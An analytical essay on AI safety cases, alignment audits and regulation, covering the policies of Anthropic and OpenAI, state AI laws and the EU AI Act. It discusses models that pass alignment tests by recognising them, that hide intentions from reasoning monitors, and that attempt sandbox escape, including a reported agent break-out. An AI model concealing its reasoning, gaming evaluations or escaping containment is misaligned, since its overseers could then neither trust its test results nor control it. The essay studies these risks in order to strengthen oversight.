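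On its Roadmap page, Anthropic argues that its tests and monitoring support a "very low (though not negligible)" estimate of the chance that its models will commit catastrophic sabotage. A reader can't tell whether this means one chance in a thousand or one in a million. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic sketched a more demanding ideal for future safety cases: a clear and checkable argument, ideally one that put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system. They thought a mathematical guarantee was probably infeasible and expected a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

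Even a rough limit would let outsiders estimate the total risk a company was accepting. If a company accepted a risk of 1 in 1,000 for each model and released ten models a year, the total would be about 1 percent a year, assuming the risks were independent. Many people who wouldn't object to a risk described as "very low" might object to that.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy tied dangerous capabilities to its ASL standards, which Anthropic described as sets of technical and operational measures. Version 3.0 instead recommends, as its general standard, that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained a risk. This has a practical advantage because nobody knows which measures will work on future models, but outsiders find an argument harder to check than a list of measures.

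Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. Anthropic has since partly addressed this objection by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Outside reviewers can disagree with the company, as METR did when it concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its research threshold. But they can only report that an argument is weak, and the company still decides what to do.

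### OpenAI's reviews, from training to release

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety cases for training apply the same idea at an earlier stage. They cover reinforcement learning but not the use of models by employees and customers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI wants developers to argue that they have trained the model to behave well and that they can contain and monitor it.

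For alignment, the guidelines first recommend that developers use AI agents and human reviewers to clean up the tasks in their training data, and penalise models that exploit flaws in a task to earn a reward. Developers should also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. A model punished for writing down bad intentions might learn to leave them out while still acting on them, and monitors that read its reasoning would then miss them.

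Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set "blocking thresholds" for this. These thresholds are the closest thing to a pass mark in the guidelines, because a run that exceeded one could not go ahead. OpenAI lets each developer choose its own threshold, so a lax developer could set one too high for any model to reach.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that OpenAI wants several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review the safety case for a training run, each with the power to veto the run. OpenAI also wants the managers responsible for a run to answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The veto rule is stricter than a majority vote because one veto is enough to stop a run. But the reviewers all work for OpenAI, so pressure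 from its chief executive could sway all of them.

Mowshowitz calls the guidelines a good aspirational list, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants OpenAI to count an incident of misalignment from the moment a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. If a developer counted only successful escapes, a stronger sandbox would improve its record even if the model tried to escape just as often.

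The two reviews OpenAI described in November, one before employees use a model and one before customers get it, cover the rest of the model's life. OpenAI relies most on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of the model's alignment. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls in the system around it. Alignment therefore matters most at the two reviews, where a false pass would put a misaligned model in contact with the outside world.

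At each stage, OpenAI asks whether all the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and reach. This is reasonable engineering, since no single protection is perfect. But a model can pass this test because its monitors improved, even if its alignment did not, so a pass is poor evidence that OpenAI is closer to solving alignment. OpenAI's most exact figures also tend to concern control. For example, IT之家 reports that OpenAI's "control room" can stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for how aligned a model must be before employees may use it.

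### Why alignment resists a pass mark

Developers could be more specific than this, but they have three good reasons to find it difficult.

A misaligned model may pass an alignment test because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of being misaligned, that an aligned model always passes, and that a misaligned one passes only if it recognises the test. If a misaligned model has a 10 percent chance of recognising the test, a pass lowers the probability of misalignment from 20 percent to about 2 percent. If it has a 90 percent chance, a pass lowers the probability only to about 18 percent. The developer sees the same result in both cases, so a pass means little unless the developer knows how often the model recognises tests. OpenAI's blocking thresholds address this, but a developer that looks for recognition in the model's written reasoning will miss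 cases where the model recognises a test without writing that down.

Good behaviour is also weak evidence about rare failures. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent tests that it can't distinguish from real work, its developer can be 95 percent confident only that it misbehaves less than about once in 1,000 tasks. At a million tasks a day, the model could still misbehave almost 1,000 times a day. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence, the developer would need about three million clean tests, and the tests would have to resemble the rare situations in which the failure occurs.

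AI systems increasingly help produce the evidence about alignment. Anthropic used Claude to look for faults in Claude's training data, and OpenAI wants agents to help clean up its own training data. In 2023 OpenAI's main plan was to hand most alignment research to an automated researcher. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10 percent of the faults together miss only 1 percent, but two copies of one model with the same blind spots still miss 10 percent. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem in its guidelines. According to IT之家, it asks developers to be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, such as generating data or grading other models, so that they can undo its influence.

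These difficulties affect arguments for alignment as well as pass marks, because both have to rest on the same tests. They are a reason to publish weaker claims with known error rates and to say which risks the tests can't measure.

### What safety engineers object to

AI developers borrowed the safety case from older industries. British nuclear regulation formally introduced it in 1965, and engineers now also use it for cars, health care and tall buildings. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues proposed that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk.

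Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think writers on AI have done a poor job of borrowing the safety case from other industries. In those industries, engineers work on a safety case from the start of a system's design until they take the system out of service. Writers on AI have mostly used it to justify a finished model just before release. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development. Engineers do test the engines, for instance by simulating a bird strike, but a successful test is only one part of the case.

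A full AI safety case would therefore have to explain the developer's earlier choices. Feakins and colleagues suggest that a developer might change its training data to limit what a model learns about weapons. Before building a new kind of model, its managers might also consider whether better performance justifies reasoning that humans can't follow. Feakins and colleagues think the developer's organisation and culture probably matter more as models become more capable, whereas an earlier paper implied that arguments about culture were relevant only to less capable systems.

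They also find faults in how AI researchers construct the arguments. One published example gives test results as evidence that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why those results would support the claim. If developers drop the methods that made safety cases useful in other industries, success there is no longer a reason to trust safety cases for AI. The result could be "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision somebody has already made.

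This is a serious criticism, particularly for a company that writes its safety case when a finished model is waiting for release. Supporters of AI safety cases can answer some of it. Buhl and colleagues included development decisions in their definition. The researchers who focused on deployment did so deliberately, and said their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. In its 2026 guidelines, OpenAI goes further by asking for a case during training, although Feakins and colleagues would probably object that it still treats training and deployment separately.

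Another reply is that AI developers don't yet understand their designs as well as aircraft engineers do. An engineer who chooses the shape and material of a turbine blade knows why it should hold, whereas an AI developer who chooses the data and rewards can still be surprised by the resulting behaviour. OpenAI gives this as its reason for doubting that AI safety cases can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Because nobody fully understands the design, developers have to rely more on tests. This explains why AI safety cases are weak, but doesn't justify treating them as strong.

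Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety cases into rigid standards, because a case should change as engineers learn more about a system. Their objection is compatible with asking developers for fixed criteria. A developer can keep revising its overall argument and still specify in advance a few test results that would invalidate it, just as an aircraft maker doesn't rewrite the bird-strike test after an engine fails.

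### Asking scientists and the public

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Under these conditions, developers would not decide when to proceed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first signatories.

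In 2023 OpenAI also wanted to convince other researchers, but it planned to keep building in the meantime. Under the Statement, nobody may build superintelligence until the researchers are convinced, so a developer that failed to persuade them would have to wait. The Statement also requires public support because the public would bear the risk, though such support is not evidence that a system is safe. People may reasonably refuse a risk that experts consider small. Altman and Brockman accept a version of this when they let society decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence.

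The Statement is as vague as most company policies about when its conditions would be met. It doesn't specify which scientists count, how many of them make a broad consensus, or how to measure public support. A short declaration for thousands of people to sign could hardly include these details, but a law based on it would have to. Lawmakers could name a panel and require, for instance, that 80 percent of its members agree in two surveys a year apart. It would be reasonable to keep the ban while most experts still thought the system was unsafe, though a developer might complain that the panel would never agree, as New Jersey complained about its old condition for nuclear plants.

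### A criterion that could fail

A single company can publish a criterion more testable than "very low" risk without a scientific consensus. Anthropic's retired goal included testing its assessments on deliberately misaligned models, but it lacked figures and an outside judge. The version below adds both, and all its numbers are illustrative.

> By 1 July 2027, an outside team will give our alignment auditors forty copies of our most capable model. The team will have trained twenty copies to pursue and conceal goals that it chose, and given the other twenty harmless extra training. Our auditors will not know which are which. They will have ten days, and may use any AI tool except the model they are auditing. We pass if they identify at least eighteen of the twenty altered copies and wrongly flag no more than two of the others. The outside team will publish the result whether we pass or fail.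 If we fail, or do not take the test by that date, we will say publicly that we cannot reliably detect misalignment in our own models. We will not cite alignment audits as a reason to release a model until we pass with forty new copies.

The test is hard to pass by luck. If the auditors could detect only 70 percent of the altered copies, they would have less than a 4 percent chance of finding eighteen or more. The limit on false accusations prevents them from passing by accusing every copy. Auditors who were right 95 percent of the time about both altered and unaltered copies would pass about 85 percent of the time, so even a good team might need a second attempt. The outside team should publish every attempt, because otherwise a company could retake the test in private until it passed.

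Passing the audit would not prove that the company's actual model is aligned. Suppose the auditors catch 90 percent of misaligned models and wrongly accuse 10 percent of aligned ones. If the actual model had a 20 percent chance of being misaligned before the audit, a clean result would reduce that to about 3 percent. But a goal that a model develops on its own may be harder to find than one that somebody recently planted. If the auditors could catch only half of the models with such goals, a clean result would reduce the chance to about 12 percent. The company should publish both figures and explain which one it believes.

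Training forty copies would cost far less than building a new model, and the company could continue its other work while preparing. If it failed, it could improve its methods and try again, but in the meantime its executives could not tell a legislature that their audits had shown the model to be safe.

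## Laws, auditors and inspectors as enforcement

Until recently, a developer that published the test above, failed it and cited its audits anyway would have risked little besides its reputation. Three American states have now passed laws that require the largest developers to follow their own safety policies. A stronger law would set the condition itself and let a public official stop the work until the developer met it. New York's legislature passed something close to that in 2025, but replaced it before it took effect.

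### What each law requires

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only harm from a model that gives expert help with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

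The framework has to describe how the developer recognises a dangerous model and what safeguards it applies, but the law sets no thresholds of its own and doesn't require a commitment to halt. If a developer writes that it will stop training when safeguards are missing, it has to stop, but if it promises only to consider appropriate measures, it can continue training once it has considered them.

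The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains almost the same duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) does too, but its framework duty doesn't start until 2028. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5.

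From 2027, Illinois will also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, so unlike an applicant for a nuclear licence, a developer needs no safeguards to file one. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

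New York's original text went further by barring a developer from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. Legislators, rather than the company, wrote this condition for halting releases. The 2026 amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with a version modelled on California's.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulates developers more directly. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks whatever their own policies say, and the European Commission can require them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary Code of Practice also agree to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. This is a halt clause, though the company is the first to judge whether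 the risks are acceptable.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish a framework** | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Code signatories must write one |
| **Follow it** | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Code signatories agree to |
| **Halt if safeguards are missing** | Only if the framework says so | Only if the framework says so | Only if the framework says so | Code signatories agree to; the Commission can withdraw a model |
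| **After a material change** | Publish it with reasons within 30 days | Same | Same | Code signatories notify the EU's AI Office |
| **Highest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | Attorney general | European Commission |

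### Changing the framework first

A duty to follow your own policy is worth little if you can rewrite the policy whenever it gets in the way. The three states require, in nearly identical wording, that a company that makes a "material modification" to its framework publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The provision doesn't require advance notice, a waiting period or anyone's approval. California's law also doesn't define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out.

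Suppose a framework forbids the release of any model that scores above 60 on a weapons test, and a new model scores 70 on 1 March. The developer could raise the limit to 75 on 2 March, release the model on 3 March and explain the change by 1 April.

However, by the day of release the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements. An honest summary would almost have to reveal that the limit had moved, and a materially misleading one would be a separate violation. A prosecutor might also argue that the old framework binds the company until it publishes the new one. But the summary is due only when outsiders get access to a model. If the company kept the model for its own research, the public might not learn of the higher limit until a month after the research began.

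Anthropic's own policy is stricter than the law here, since it has to publish a new version by the day the version takes effect.

A developer could close the gap itself. Its framework has to describe how the developer updates it, and the developer has to follow it. If the framework made looser rules wait a year before taking effect, like the draft commitment above, a developer that loosened a rule overnight would arguably be breaking the law as well as its promise. Legislators could also write the delay into the statute, which would burden honest companies very little.

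Companies can also limit what the law can hold them to by writing a separate framework for regulators. OpenAI's leaves out the duty to halt development that its Preparedness Framework contains. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic also wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its scaling policy, and he takes this as proof that companies will submit one thing for the law and another "for real". This might not protect them in court, because California defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the title, and an attorney general could argue that the older documents count too.

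A legal duty to follow its own policy may discourage a company from making strict promises. Once the company can be sued for breaking the policy, its lawyers have a reason to recommend a vaguer one.

### What a breach would cost

California's maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company the framework duty covers. In the earlier hypothetical, a developer gained $3 billion by breaking its promise. To cancel that gain, courts would have to find 3,000 violations in California, or about 1,000 in Illinois or New York. New York's original penalties were ten times higher, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The European maximum is much larger and would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover.

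The American fines alone will deter hardly any company from a profitable breach. A public lawsuit could hurt a company more, because it might expose internal records and give customers and staff a reason to leave.

The ban on false statements may prove more useful than the duty to follow the framework. In all three states it covers any materially false or misleading statement about a developer's catastrophic risks or how it manages them, wherever the developer makes it. A company that had failed the audit test above and then told legislators that its audits showed the model to be safe might be breaking this rule. The laws exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, so it would be very hard to prosecute someone for stating a belief such as Amodei's that AI can be built safely.

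Of the three states' attorneys general, only California's could have acted in 2026, because the duties in New York and Illinois have not yet begun. A case might resemble the Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex. In its defence, OpenAI said it had read its own table of requirements differently. California's law has a good-faith exception for false statements, but not for failing to follow a framework.

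Private citizens can do little. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their laws, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, while California reserves the civil penalties for its attorney general. (Somebody has nevertheless sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop AI development, according to a headline in the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*.)

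An attorney general also has to find out that something went wrong. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, and New York and Illinois within 72 hours. But the definition is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception by a model counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI arguably would not have had to report its agents' break-out in July 2026.

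Employees may be a better source of information. California forbids developers to silence or punish employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation, and lets those employees sue over retaliation. This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so a training engineer who noticed a skipped test might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

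### Auditors and evaluators

From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient.

The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a copy of the report that it has redacted itself. Even the attorney general is entitled only to a redacted copy on request, although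 another section anticipates that the state may sometimes hold the full report.

Annual audits are a real improvement on a company's own word. But the auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, and the law doesn't require anyone to assess whether the framework is any good. Third-party certification in the chemical industry had the same limit and showed no discernible effect on emissions. A year is also a long time between audits when developers release new models every few months.

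An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required annual audits starting in 2030. That date was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee wrote in a later analysis that the legislature dropped the audits in response to opposition.

Anthropic's policy provides for outside checks that no law requires. About once a year, an outsider checks whether the company followed its own procedures, which is close to what Illinois will require. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also call for outside reviews of Risk Reports, so executives are not the only ones who decide who examines the reports. But Anthropic can redact the evidence reviewers rely on, as it did in METR's case, so readers can't always check the reviewers' conclusions.

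Embedded evaluators could see more than an annual auditor because they could watch staff decide whether a model has reached a trigger, while there is still time to object. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to match it. Both did so voluntarily, so the evaluators' access depends on an agreement that the company can narrow, and Mowshowitz thinks both companies have already done this.

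What evaluators may publish also matters, because an evaluator who works inside a company but may not disclose any findings is of little use to a legislator.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends part of this to other developers. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Amodei writes that it advocates industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluation. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would face embarrassment but no penalty.

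Some legislators want to give AI companies less say over who audits them. DLA Piper (2026) describes proposals for the federal government to license and oversee the organisations that audit developers, and a Virginia law that requires officials to study whether such a system is feasible. Developers would still hire their own auditor, but they would have to choose a licensed one, and an auditor that was too lenient could lose its licence.

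### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic backed all three state laws, and by June 2026 it regarded them as insufficient. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei then called for mandatory outside testing and for a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft before they fly. His essay of 30 November asks for more. Mathur reports the content of its five principles:

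1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block a release, internal use or training if the risk was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent assessors would get employee-like access to judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate.
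4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model in research on its successors. Regulators could extend the wait, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026).
5. **Pacing.** Nobody could train or deploy a model beyond set capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The fifth principle is an if-then commitment in the form of a law. It has a trigger and a halt clause but, at least in outline, no competitor clause. The second principle is as important, because the power to block training covers models that a company never intends to sell. None of the three state laws contains either principle.

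The essay is an early outline, and it leaves the hardest parts to others, who would have to set the thresholds and decide what counts as a matching improvement. A regulator would have no better tests than the developer, but it could refuse permission, which a company's own staff may find much harder. Mowshowitz supports the proposals but doubts that the audits would have any enforcement power, and he expects that a company such as xAI or Meta could game a required risk report if it wanted to.

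Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied with the law. These conditions matter because a weak federal law that overrode SB 53 could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

### Whether voluntary promises could be enough

The main argument for a law is that it binds all developers at once. In the race described earlier, each developer gained 1 by continuing, whether or not its rival stopped. A penalty worth more than 1 for continuing would make both stop, but no company can impose that penalty on its rivals.

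Companies could try to bind one another by contract, but competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking competition law. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) advise them on limiting that risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. A halt required by law would not depend on a private agreement.

American law doesn't bind Chinese developers, and Trump has used the risk of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei proposes blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off its remote access to data centres, so that American companies can be careful without China catching up. If these controls were widely evaded, a law could end the race among American companies but not the race with China.

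One objection is that legislators will lock in rules before anyone knows which rules are right. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a newsletter essay by a former government official, proposes transparency requirements and a three-year moratorium on several kinds of state AI law, during which courts would deal with harms under existing liability law. The objection has some merit because the right threshold is uncertain. California covers models above 10²⁶ operations, Anthropic's June proposal would have started at 10²⁵, and Anthropic expects the computing power needed for a dangerous model to fall. SB 53 has state officials review its definitions every year, but they can only recommend changes. Liability is a poor substitute, though, if no court could compensate for the harm. Legislators could write the duty to halt into law and let an agency update the thresholds.

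A more practical worry is that regulators will lack expertise. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, and Illinois sends them to its emergency management agency. New York is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk. All of them will have to hire people whom AI companies also want. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. A regulator with the power to block training could misuse it, for instance to favour one company. Court review and having to publish its reasons would limit this, as they did when judges overruled the nuclear regulator in 2012, but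 the outline does not cover such details.

Le Pogam also argues that rules aimed at frontier companies let incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. The second claim is doubtful, since the $500 million revenue threshold exempts most newcomers from the heaviest duties. The first has better support. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that New York scaled back its law after pressure from the technology industry. Under that pressure, the state dropped a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. In Illinois, late amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of proprietary information, according to My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Companies do know things about audits that legislators don't, and Illinois kept the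 audit requirement after hearing their advice.
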